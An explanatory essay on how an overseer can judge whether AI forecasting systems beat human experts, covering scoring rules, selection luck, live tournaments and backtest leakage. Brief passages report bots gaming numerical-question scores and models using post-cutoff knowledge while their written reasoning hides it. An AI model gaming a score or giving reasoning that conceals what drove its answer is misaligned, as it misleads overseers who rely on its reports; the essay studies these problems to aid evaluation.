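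Rare, grave events raise a different problem because they hardly affect the average score. Suppose ten of the 100 questions are about coups that each have a 5% chance, and the agency gives 5% every time while the AI gives 0%. The AI's expected Brier score is then 0.05² = 0.0025 worse than the agency's on each of these questions, which reduces its lead over the full set by only 0.00025. Even if one of the coups happens, that question reduces the AI's lead by only about 0.001 once averaged over all 100. Its lead of 0.03 would barely change, even though failing to foresee the coup could be disastrous for the embassy. An overseer would need about 600 such questions, including roughly 30 coups, to distinguish the two sources by their Brier scores on those questions alone.

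A different scoring rule can penalise complacency more. *Who has the best probabilities?* describes a proper scoring rule for earthquakes, under which a forecaster who gives probability q scores 1 − q if nothing happens and 1 − q + ln q if there is an earthquake. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the score by almost 0.1 if nothing happens, but reduces the further penalty for an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3. A source that said 0% would face an infinite penalty if an earthquake happened. Catastrophes are still rare, though, so a record with a single coup in it would mostly show how the two sources did on that coup.

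### The best of twenty

So far the AI has been the only challenger. Now suppose that its developer tried 20 versions on the same 100 questions and showed the overseer the one with the best score. Suppose also that every version is exactly as good as the agency, so that any lead is luck. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected lead of the best version is therefore

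1.87 × 0.02 ≈ 0.037,

which is more than the 0.03 that the overseer saw. The chance that at least one of the 20 would lead by 0.03 or more is 1 − 0.933²⁰, or about 75%. For a single version chosen in advance, it was 7%.

The expected lead grows slowly as the number of entries increases. The best of five equally skilled entries would lead by 0.023 on average, and the best of 100 by 0.050. The best of 527, the number of AI entries in one recent analysis, would lead by about 0.061.

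These figures assume that each version's luck is independent. Versions of the same system will share much of their luck, which reduces the effect of selection. If their leads have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 would lead by about 0.026. Goldstein and colleagues chose the formula that beat the ICPM from a set of about twenty, and shared luck probably reduced the effect there too.

Shrinking the lead towards the prior accounts for selection in principle, if the prior is right for each version separately and their luck is independent. But under that prior, in which versions differ in skill, the best of 20 should have led by about 0.053. A best lead of only 0.03 suggests that the versions are closer together in skill than the prior assumed, or worse on average, so the overseer should lower the estimate below 0.015. To do this, the overseer has to know that there were 19 other versions.

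The remedy is a fresh test after the selection. The developer names one version and stops changing it, and the overseer scores it on new questions and ignores the old results. If the version is no better than the agency, its expected lead is now 0 instead of 0.037, because the luck that got it chosen doesn't affect the new results. If it is better, it should lead again, though probably by less than before, because of regression to the mean. An alternative that needs fewer questions is to choose with half of them and test with the other half, but this makes the choice less reliable and the test less precise. Either method works only if a single candidate takes the second test. If five equally good finalists take it and the developer reports the winner, the expected lead from luck is back to 0.023.

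### Choosing the questions

A developer with only one system can get much the same benefit by selecting among questions. If the 100 questions are split evenly among five regions, the standard error for each region is 0.20 / √20, or about 0.045, so an AI that is exactly as good as the agency should lead by about 0.05 in its best region. The developer could truthfully advertise a large lead in, say, Central Asia, and the agency could do the same with its own best region.

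Forecasters can also select questions before they answer. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) uses data from a public website where people forecast whatever they like, so someone who sticks to easy questions will get a better Brier score. To correct for this, the study standardised the scores on each question by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that forecasters got credit only for doing better than others on the same question. Standardising removes differences in difficulty, but it would not stop the developer from advertising the Central Asia results. To prevent that, the overseer needs to fix the list of questions, and the groups that will be scored separately, before either source answers.

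The overseer's timing can also introduce selection. People tend to look for an alternative to an agency just after it has missed something important. Some of that failure was probably bad luck, so the agency will tend to do better the following year whether or not it changes anything, and the overseer may credit some of that improvement to an AI adopted in the meantime.

### When selection finds real skill

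Selection is also how people find good forecasters. In *Book Review* (2016), on Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that "superforecaster" is a rank given to the top two percent of forecasters, so some people will always qualify. It therefore matters whether they are still good the next year.

Picking the winner of a tournament is a poor way to find the best forecaster. Suppose the savant competes on 100 questions near even odds against 20 rivals, each 10 percentage points off in random directions. Each rival has a 16% chance of beating the savant, so the savant's chance of beating them all is about 0.84²⁰, or 3%. Choosing one of the 21 at random would find the savant more often, 5% of the time. The savant is likely to beat any one rival, but the luckiest of the 20 usually finishes ahead. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* describes a version of this result.

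Picking a group works better, because the members' separate luck tends to average out. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe what happened to the first superforecasters. After the first season, the Good Judgment Project took the five best performers from each of twelve experimental groups and put these 60 people into five elite teams. If the first season had been mostly luck, they should have fallen back towards the others in the second, which had 114 new questions. These are average scores from the second season, on the 0 to 2 scale, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

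| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were well ahead at every stage, and Mellers and colleagues found no evidence of regression to the mean. A follow-up from the same project, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), reports that they kept up their accuracy over hundreds of questions for two years in a row. Luck alone could hardly have produced this result in a fresh test, which is the kind of test the developer's best version needs.

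However, the test changed the forecasters' circumstances as well as their questions. The superforecasters now worked with other excellent forecasters, which may have offset the expected regression. The 2015 paper calls superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created". Figures from Tetlock's book, which Kokotajlo quotes, also suggest that the teams helped. The correlation between all forecasters' performance in one year and the next was 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. If skill and luck were normally distributed, that correlation would keep only about a quarter of the top 2% in the top 2%. The elite teams are the most likely reason for the difference, though a normal distribution may not fit the best forecasters well.

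In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) measured how consistently forecasters who worked alone performed. Scores on two random halves of each person's questions had a correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between seasons was only about 0.45. We should therefore expect a forecaster who scored two standard deviations better than average in one season to score about 0.9 standard deviations better than average in the next. Changes in people's lives and in the kinds of questions asked may explain some of the drop in correlation. A standard error that an overseer calculates from last year's questions thus understates the uncertainty about performance on next year's.

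These correlations play the same role as the weight w. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) treat an observed score as true skill plus random error, and w is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. That share was high in the Good Judgment Project partly because its thousands of volunteers differed widely in skill. A competent AI and a competent agency probably differ much less, so it takes more questions to tell which is better. This is also why Atanasov and Himmelstein can recommend about 100 questions for picking out the top 2% of a crowd. Such a group will still be good if it includes some people who were merely lucky, whereas an overseer choosing between two sources has no other picks to offset a mistake.

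Himmelstein and colleagues also found that intelligence tests and similar measures helped predict accuracy when there were few past scores, but past accuracy became the better predictor as scores accumulated. Similarly, the overseer's prior matters less as the AI's record gets longer.

*Human judgement forecasting tournaments* found little sign of persistent skill among English public health workers. Seventeen took part in one tournament and nine of them in a second, and the nine workers' scores in the two hardly correlated. This is weak evidence about whether skill persists, because even a fairly strong correlation could easily fail to appear among so few people. The Norwegian tournament's result also needs some caution, because its 60 best participants were picked over its full three years. The scores that made them look as accurate as the American superforecasters may therefore include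 some of the luck that got them picked.

### Success stories and missing failures

Selection is hardest to correct when it determines which results are made public. If many companies each had an AI that was truly better than the experts by 0.02, and each tested it on 100 questions but announced the result only if the lead was significant, about 17% would make an announcement. The average announced lead would be about 0.05, two and a half times the true lead, even though every company scored its forecasts correctly and reported its result truthfully. A company can also keep checking its results and stop when they look good. If it tests at the 5% level after every 100 questions, up to 500, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

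Trading stories are an extreme case. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander describes meeting a startup founder at a conference who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them both but allows that the second result could be luck. Neither story comes with a count of the people who tried something similar and failed, and those people are unlikely to talk about it at a conference.

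Still, the size of the gain limits how much luck can explain. If the bets were fair and there were no fees, no strategy could have more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance (35 / 2,000,000) of turning $35 into $2 million. One such success would be likely by chance only after tens of thousands of similar attempts, which is a lot even for a popular market. If the founder's account is accurate, the AI probably had an advantage over the people it was betting against.

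The advantage need not have been enormous. Suppose the AI found bets priced at 50% that had a 60% chance of winning, and staked 20% of its money each time, the fraction that makes money grow fastest in the long run. Its money would typically grow by about 2% per bet. At that rate, about 540 successive bets would turn $35 into $2 million. According to Alexander, such systems can bet on hundreds of markets every week.

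But the AI could choose those markets and pass over any question on which it had no advantage. An overseer who needs a forecast about the coup can't let the AI pick a different country. Alexander also reports that the founder doesn't expect to repeat the feat because his AI has already taken the easy money. Profits are also a less reliable sign of lasting skill than Brier scores are. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in the Good Judgment Project, the correlations between forecasters' rankings in successive seasons were 0.37 and 0.44 for rankings based on Brier scores, but only 0.25 and 0.18 for rankings based on market earnings.

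The founder's company, Preseen, has also entered its AI in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions that the entrants do not choose. The AI came third in spring 2026 and was 40th partway through the summer tournament.

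## Have AI systems matched the best human forecasters in live tests?

An AI won that summer tournament. It was the first AI to win a Metaculus Cup, according to an Economist article that ran in the Hindustan Times as *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In July, when *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* appeared, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning.

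The Cup is one of three live comparisons between AI systems and skilled humans, meaning that both sides forecast before anyone knew the answers. The others are ForecastBench, a continuous test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, and a series of matches on Metaculus between bots and professional forecasters. By 2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with the best humans in all three, but the matches are much stronger evidence than the Cup.

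### The Metaculus Cup

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the summer tournament's standings on August 20, about a week before the next Cup began. A bot called laertes led with 660.6 points, the human forecaster benshindel was second with 620.6, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

First place in such a contest is weak evidence of skill. If those five AI systems and the five humans around them were equally good, an AI would win half the time, so the AI's win is unsurprising even if the best AI systems are no better than the best humans. Two AI systems (laertes and manticAI) and two humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer, which is somewhat more informative. But with so few questions, luck could still have a large effect on the rankings.

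The human entrants may also have had help. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, says top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. De Neufville now thinks they are close, but describes the recent tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. Metaculus (2026) opened the next Cup on August 28, and it runs until January 1, 2027.

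### ForecastBench

ForecastBench asks far more questions than the Cup. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that a new round starts every two weeks and that software updates the scores every night as answers come in. Half of a forecaster's score comes from each of two kinds of question:

- Dataset questions, which software writes from templates and regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict.
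- Market questions, which come from Metaculus, two prediction markets and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One from 2025 asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of September.

Superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, and the institute uses the median of their forecasts as its human benchmark. Developers may enter any system. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then produces the final probability from their reasoning.

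In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as they stood when he wrote his October column. They use an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always answers 50% gets 50. A forecaster who always gave 68.9% to whatever happened would get 68.9. These three examples fit the formula

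index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score),

which makes it possible to translate the index into approximate Brier scores on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Forecaster | Index | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary humans | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models with no special tuning | over 61 | 0.15 |

The gap between the superforecasters and the best AI is about 0.0006 Brier points, which is too small for an overseer to notice. The gap between the best AI systems and an untuned model is about 0.05, so an overseer who asks an ordinary chatbot about the coup should not expect the accuracy of the systems at the top of the table.

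The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases its claim on one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the system would trail by at least the observed margin about 41% of the time by chance. All four values are well above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the institute calls these systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters.

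But failing to find a difference does not prove equality, and the four p-values show that some contests were closer than others. With a flat prior, a one-sided p-value is roughly the probability that the trailing forecaster is actually better. Cassi's system would then have about a 41% chance of being better than the superforecasters, and Google DeepMind's about a 14% chance. A prior centred on a tie would move both figures towards 50%. The institute says its results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

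AI systems matched superforecasters sooner than forecasters had expected. In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. At about the time of the survey, the best AI system's score on market questions was almost 50% worse than the superforecasters'. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions as well. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary results, which the institute publishes once at least 225 of an entry's questions have resolved.

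### Adjusting for different questions

The superforecasters and today's AI systems have never answered the same questions. Their scores are comparable only if the institute's statistical adjustment correctly accounts for the difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions.

Such an adjustment needs forecasters who answered both sets. In a simplified example, if an old language model scored 0.20 on the 2024 questions and 0.16 on the 2026 questions, the new questions look 0.04 easier. If a new AI system scores 0.06 on the 2026 questions, the adjustment adds 0.04, giving an estimated score of 0.10 on the 2024 questions.

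This works only if the new questions are easier for everyone by the same amount. Suppose more of the 2026 questions depend on that week's news, which the old model cannot look up. The old model would then do worse on them than a superforecaster would, making the new questions look harder than they are. Superforecasters might have found them 0.05 easier, and the new system's score should then be 0.11, which would put it behind.

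The problem gets worse with time. If no single model has answered questions throughout the period, the comparison has to rely on a chain of models, and each link adds error. Four links, each with an independent standard error of 0.005, would give a total standard error of 0.01, about sixteen times the gap between the superforecasters and the best AI. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation "grows less reliable over time".

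It promised to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that this work was under way. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a review of the field dated November 19, still cited the July result.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids the adjustment by giving humans and bots the same questions in the same week. Its FutureEval series began in 2024. In the spring 2026 tournament, held from January to April, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus picks its professionals for their records on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

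According to Metaculus, the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had to answer in the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see what the professionals had said. For yes/no questions, Metaculus took the median forecast of the ten professionals and the median of ten bots.

It chose those ten bots by their scores on the other 198 questions, so the 99 shared questions are a fresh test. ForecastBench, however, identifies its top system from the same questions that produce that system's score. Because Cassi came top among so many entries, its score probably overstates its skill a little.

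The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots said b, the professionals said p and the event happened, the bots' score is

100 × ln(b / p).

If the event did not happen, the formula uses 1 − b and 1 − p instead. Suppose the bots had given the coup a 20% chance and the professionals had given it a 70% chance. The bots would score −125 if the coup happened and +98 if it did not. A score of zero means both teams did equally well.

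These are the average scores for each season. The last column translates them by supposing that the professionals gave 70% to the correct answer.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57% |
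| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | 70% |

The bots made no clear progress against the professionals over the first four tournaments, but they had almost caught up by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a summer gap of 0.26, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2, and the summer interval in the table extends about two standard errors on each side of the gap.

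The one-point change between the spring and summer 2026 results, from nearly level to level, could easily be chance (p = 0.784), so it is not good evidence of further progress. The summer interval is also wider than the spring one, so the summer result rules out less.

To argue that the two teams were equal, one first has to decide how small a gap is small enough to ignore. Suppose an overseer doesn't care about gaps of less than 5 points, which is roughly the difference between 70% and 67%. The spring interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero, so it supports the claim that the teams were equal for practical purposes on questions of this kind, but the summer interval extends outside that range and doesn't support it. Pooling the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gap of about −1.0 and an interval from about −4.1 to 2.1. However, the pooled figure treats the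 bots as if they had stayed the same between the seasons, when their makers kept improving them.

In its account of the spring tournament, Metaculus warned against calling the result a tie. The professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, and luck alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. The average scores were close only because many of the bots' wins were larger. This can happen when one side's forecasts are slightly closer to 0% or 100%. If the professionals put an unlikely event, such as a coup, at 3% and the bots put it at 6%, the professionals gain about 3 points on the bots each time it doesn't happen and lose about 69 when it does. Which team is better then depends on how often such events happen, and 99 questions may include very few of them.

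In the spring, the bots did best on questions that asked for a number, such as the average price of petrol in April. They scored +3.47 on these, compared with −2.51 on yes/no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus advises against drawing strong conclusions from these differences, because there were only 27 numerical questions and 9 multiple-choice ones. Some bots had also raised their scores on numerical questions without any insight into the event, by putting all their probability on whole numbers when the answer had to be one. Metaculus reclassified the questions where it noticed this. The yes/no result is the relevant one for the coup, and the professionals' small lead there could be luck.

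Humans still outperform bots individually. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer. These rankings are noisier than the team scores, but they changed in the same direction.

These results apply to particular systems, so an overseer can't assume that another product built on the same language model would do as well. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Metaculus also runs simple bots, which search the news and then give a language model one standard prompt. The best of them came 2nd of 96 bots in Q2 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Most of the bots that overtook it used more elaborate software around similar models, and hobbyists built seven of the top ten.

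### Is the human benchmark too weak?

The company Good Judgment has objected strongly to the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Its post *Not So Fast* (Good Judgment) compares the benchmark to a race that the superforecasters left two years ago. The company sells professional superforecasters' forecasts to governments, charities and businesses, so it would lose if people generally believed that software was just as good. The institute's president, Philip Tetlock, owes much of his reputation to superforecasters, so the institute has no obvious reason to exaggerate how well AI does against them. But the company's objections concern the test's design, and readers can check them without trusting its motives.

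The first objection is that the human benchmark dates from July 2024. Superforecasters may have improved since then, especially by using AI, and the benchmark would miss this. This is a sound objection to ForecastBench, but it does not apply to the Metaculus matches, where the professionals forecast in 2026 and still had no clear lead. In July, Good Judgment cited those matches in its own favour, noting that the professionals had won every one "by a large margin". That was out of date by September 2, when *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results.

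Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, whereas its business relies on teams. In the Good Judgment Project, teams did consistently better than individuals. ForecastBench recovers some of this benefit by taking the median of many superforecasters, but a median cannot replace a discussion in which one person points out what the others missed. Metaculus's professionals could have such discussions, but they had only three days and gained no clear lead from doing so.

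The point about updating is harder to answer, because neither test measures it well. An overseer watching for a coup will want a new forecast whenever something happens. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters became much more accurate as a question neared its end, but updating would help an AI too, so it isn't obvious that a longer contest would favour the humans. In July, one commercial system answered a question about the common cold in five minutes for $8, so an overseer could ask for a new forecast every morning.

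Good Judgment's other main objection is to the questions. The institute says that market questions often require judgement about new, one-off events, but its examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment argues that these are really dataset questions, and that its clients ask about emerging risks for which there is little data. The criticism is fair for those two examples, but the question about India and Pakistan is much closer to what a government would ask. The institute has not published a separate score for questions like it.

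*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment) quotes superforecasters with similar doubts. Several thought that AI does well with weather, sports and financial data and struggles with geopolitics. One pointed out that developers enter new systems every two weeks, so eventually one would pass the benchmark by chance. That is less of a worry when several unrelated companies reach about the same level, as Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind had by July. (Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy the market prices they are shown, which is a separate problem.)

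Good Judgment adds that in its own work for clients, AI has not matched its superforecasters. This is weak evidence, because Good Judgment gives no scores and admits that the sample is small. It would prefer a new contest with continual updating and questions from real decision-makers, which would address most of its objections.

### Is it too strong?

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced an update to ForecastBench in 2025, a commenter objected that the comparison was unfair to the AI because it set a single model's forecast against the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which already benefits from aggregation. The commenter suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

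A rough comparison from the spring match on Metaculus suggests that about half of the leading bot's deficit came from facing a group rather than individual professionals. On its own, the bot scored −4.51 against the median of the ten professionals. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, with a related score that compares each forecaster with all the others, the bot averaged 20.5 and the professionals averaged 22.6, which put it only about 2 points behind a typical professional.

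The complaint is weaker against today's top systems, because a system like Cassi's already combines several models' forecasts. How much the complaint matters also depends on what the overseer is choosing between. An agency's estimate is usually the work of many people, so an AI meant to replace it has to beat the group. For someone choosing between an AI and a single expert, the comparison with individual forecasters is the better one.

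Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, critics of predictions about superintelligence, had a different reason to expect rough parity. They argued that AI would not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained humans, because much of what happens in the world is unpredictable and trained humans are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. The results so far are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with AI that is improving steadily and happens to be passing the human level in 2026. The prediction would be refuted if bots went on to lead the professionals by a wide margin on geopolitical questions.

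An AI that matches the best human forecasters can still be wrong. Alexander gives an example from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (a famous mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize) that year at only 5%. AI then solved one. If an AI and a group of superforecasters agree, they may both be relying on the same mistaken assumption.

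### Contests without secrets

The superforecasters, professionals and bots in these three contests all worked mainly from public information, and none had secret information. The results therefore show that some AI systems use public information about as well as the best humans do, but not how an AI would compare with an intelligence agency that has informants inside a government.

One can compare AI systems with the agency indirectly. The Good Judgment Project's results suggest that superforecasters would have beaten the ICPM, so if the best AI systems now match superforecasters, they should also beat a market like the ICPM. This argument is reasonable for questions like those in IARPA's tournament, but both steps are uncertain. The first relies on contests from 2013 to 2015 against analysts who traded as a side activity, and the second relies on different questions and different superforecasters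 a decade later. Analysts in 2026 may also have their own AI systems, and could combine an AI's analysis of the news with their classified files.

As in IARPA's tournament, the choice of questions probably makes the outsider look stronger than it would be in practice. ForecastBench and Metaculus need questions that the public can follow, but secret information should matter most when a few people are hiding their plans, as before a coup.

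## What can make an AI forecaster look better than it is?

Live contests take months, so a developer who wants to know this week whether a new version has improved will usually run a backtest, a test on questions whose answers are already known. The system has to forecast as if it were still, say, July 2024, and the developer can score it the same afternoon. A vendor who wants to impress an overseer will probably present backtest results too. But in a backtest, the answers can leak to the AI. Even a live test can make an AI look better than it is if the two sides get different treatment, or if the AI can look up what other forecasters think.

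### Answers that leak

A language model learns from text up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and may have read how earlier events turned out. Telling the model to ignore everything after some earlier date only partly fixed this problem when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 Metaculus questions in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. The instruction was to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. About 200 of the questions had closed before any model's cutoff, and about 275 had closed after all of the cutoffs. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups. They did much better on the older questions, and the instruction removed only 48% of the gap.

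The older questions were hardly any easier. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011. With the instruction in place, the difference was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions about the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On later questions, which neither model's training data covered, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

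Reading the AI's stated reasons would not have exposed most of this leakage. Some cases were obvious. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, one model answered 100% and cited ratifications from after its cutoff date. But about 98% of the written reasoning contained no such slip, and the reasoning models, which gave the cleanest explanations, had the largest gaps. The gap was also much larger for politics and geopolitics (0.111) than for business (0.010), perhaps because wars and elections get so much coverage. Overseers should therefore be especially wary of backtests on political events such as coups.

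Using only questions that closed after the model's cutoff is safer, but stated cutoffs are approximate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. They admit that this could have been a good guess, since in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. A model's release date is a firmer limit, because its training must have ended by then.

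Most forecasting systems also search the news, so in a backtest the search engine has to hide everything published after the simulated forecast date. Search engines do this badly, partly because web pages change after publication. In one case, a search with a cutoff of July 2024 returned a company's share price from July 2025 because an older page included a live price display.

A search can leak information about later events even if every page it returns is old, because today's search engines rank pages by what people now find important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Similarly, a search about the country in the coup question might bring up an obscure old article about a discontented colonel because thousands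 of people looked for it after he seized power.

Sometimes a question's presence in the test reveals the answer. Suppose a backtest in 2026 includes the question "Will there be a coup in this country before 2035?" A "no" could not be certain until 2035, so if the question already has an answer, it must be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had closed early in this way. They recommend keeping only questions whose answer would be known by the time of the test, whichever answer turned out to be correct.

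Developers create a similar problem when they write questions from old news stories. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use shortcuts to get more than 80% of the yes/no questions right in the set that included this one.

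A small leak can matter because good forecasters' scores are so close together. If a system would score 0.110 without leaks, but leaks give it perfect answers to 3% of the questions, its score falls to 0.97 × 0.110 ≈ 0.107.

### Bridgewater's backtest

A lead of about that size appeared in a well-known backtest by AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Ten copies of a language model research each question separately, another model runs more searches to settle their disagreements, and a formula pushes the final probability away from 50%. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and Alur and colleagues described the result as a tie.

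The system's developers took leakage more seriously than most developers do. They had a language model flag search results that seemed to contain information from after the forecast date, then checked 502 results by hand. The model caught 16 of the 25 real leaks and raised 65 false alarms. From this, the developers estimated that 1.65% of all search results contained leaked information. The share of affected questions could be much higher, because the system reads many results for each question. If it read ten, and leaks were independent, about 15% of questions would have at least one leak.

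However, removing every flagged response raised the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, measured before the system's final corrections. In a stricter check, Alur and colleagues replaced the system's forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags, and the score rose to 0.1166. These changes are small compared with the system's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters, so blatant leaks probably don't explain the result. The checks would miss subtler leaks, such as a search engine ranking old articles higher when they turned out to matter.

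Without these checks, the team might have chosen the wrong language model for its system. On a harder set of 1,610 questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.108, better than every other model they tried and better than prediction market prices (0.111). The team then found that 17% of its searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. A developer who picks a model by its backtest score alone may be selecting for skill at finding leaked answers.

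A live test avoids this, because the answers don't exist yet. Alur and colleagues ran one in August 2025, but only 64 of its questions had closed when they scored it. The system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111. If the score differences had a standard deviation of 0.20, as in the earlier examples, the standard error would be 0.025, more than twice the system's lead. No superforecasters took part, so the live test could not confirm the system's tie with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's finding of likely parity in 2026 came from live forecasts, so it is better evidence that AI systems can reach this level.

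### Different rules for each side

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, explained that the bot, FiveThirtyNine, gave the model GPT-4o a set of news articles and a carefully written prompt. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, the bot's accuracy was 87.7%, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, and the crowd's was 87.0%. The team's Brier scores show where the lead came from:

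| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Bot, before recalibration | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd, without recalibration | 0.0952 |
| Bot, after recalibration | 0.0934 |

The bot beat the crowd only after the team had recalibrated the bot's probabilities. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* suggests a fairer test, which is whether the bot would still win if the crowd's forecasts were recalibrated the same way. FutureSearch builds forecasting systems itself and declares the conflict of interest, but the test is a good one. Recalibration had improved the bot's score by 0.0065, and the crowd needed an improvement of only 0.0018 to match the recalibrated bot.

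Recalibrating an AI system's forecasts is legitimate. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, and the AIA system corrects this with the extremizing formula that the Good Judgment Project used, setting a to √3, which turns 70% into 81%. An uncorrected average of the system's runs scored 0.1140, so it too would have trailed the superforecasters without the formula. But Alur and colleagues also recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts, using the setting that worked best for them in hindsight, and the AI system still scored better.

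When Mandel and Barnes recalibrated their Canadian analysts' forecasts, the typical calibration error fell from 0.127 to 0.042, which lowers the Brier score by about 0.127² − 0.042² ≈ 0.014. A recalibrated AI could therefore lead a similar agency by 0.01 Brier points simply because nobody had recalibrated the analysts' forecasts.

The claim about FiveThirtyNine drew heavy criticism within days, much of it in comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the forum version of the announcement. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier forecasting system, ran the team's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could correctly name who had become speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of October 2023, so its training data ran later than the team had assumed.

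Another critic tried a search on one of the team's own examples, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. With Google's cutoff set to October 2023, the top result was dated 2022 but included news from April 2024. The bot's code checked the dates stored in web pages, but this page's stored publication date was also wrong, because someone had updated the article without changing the date.

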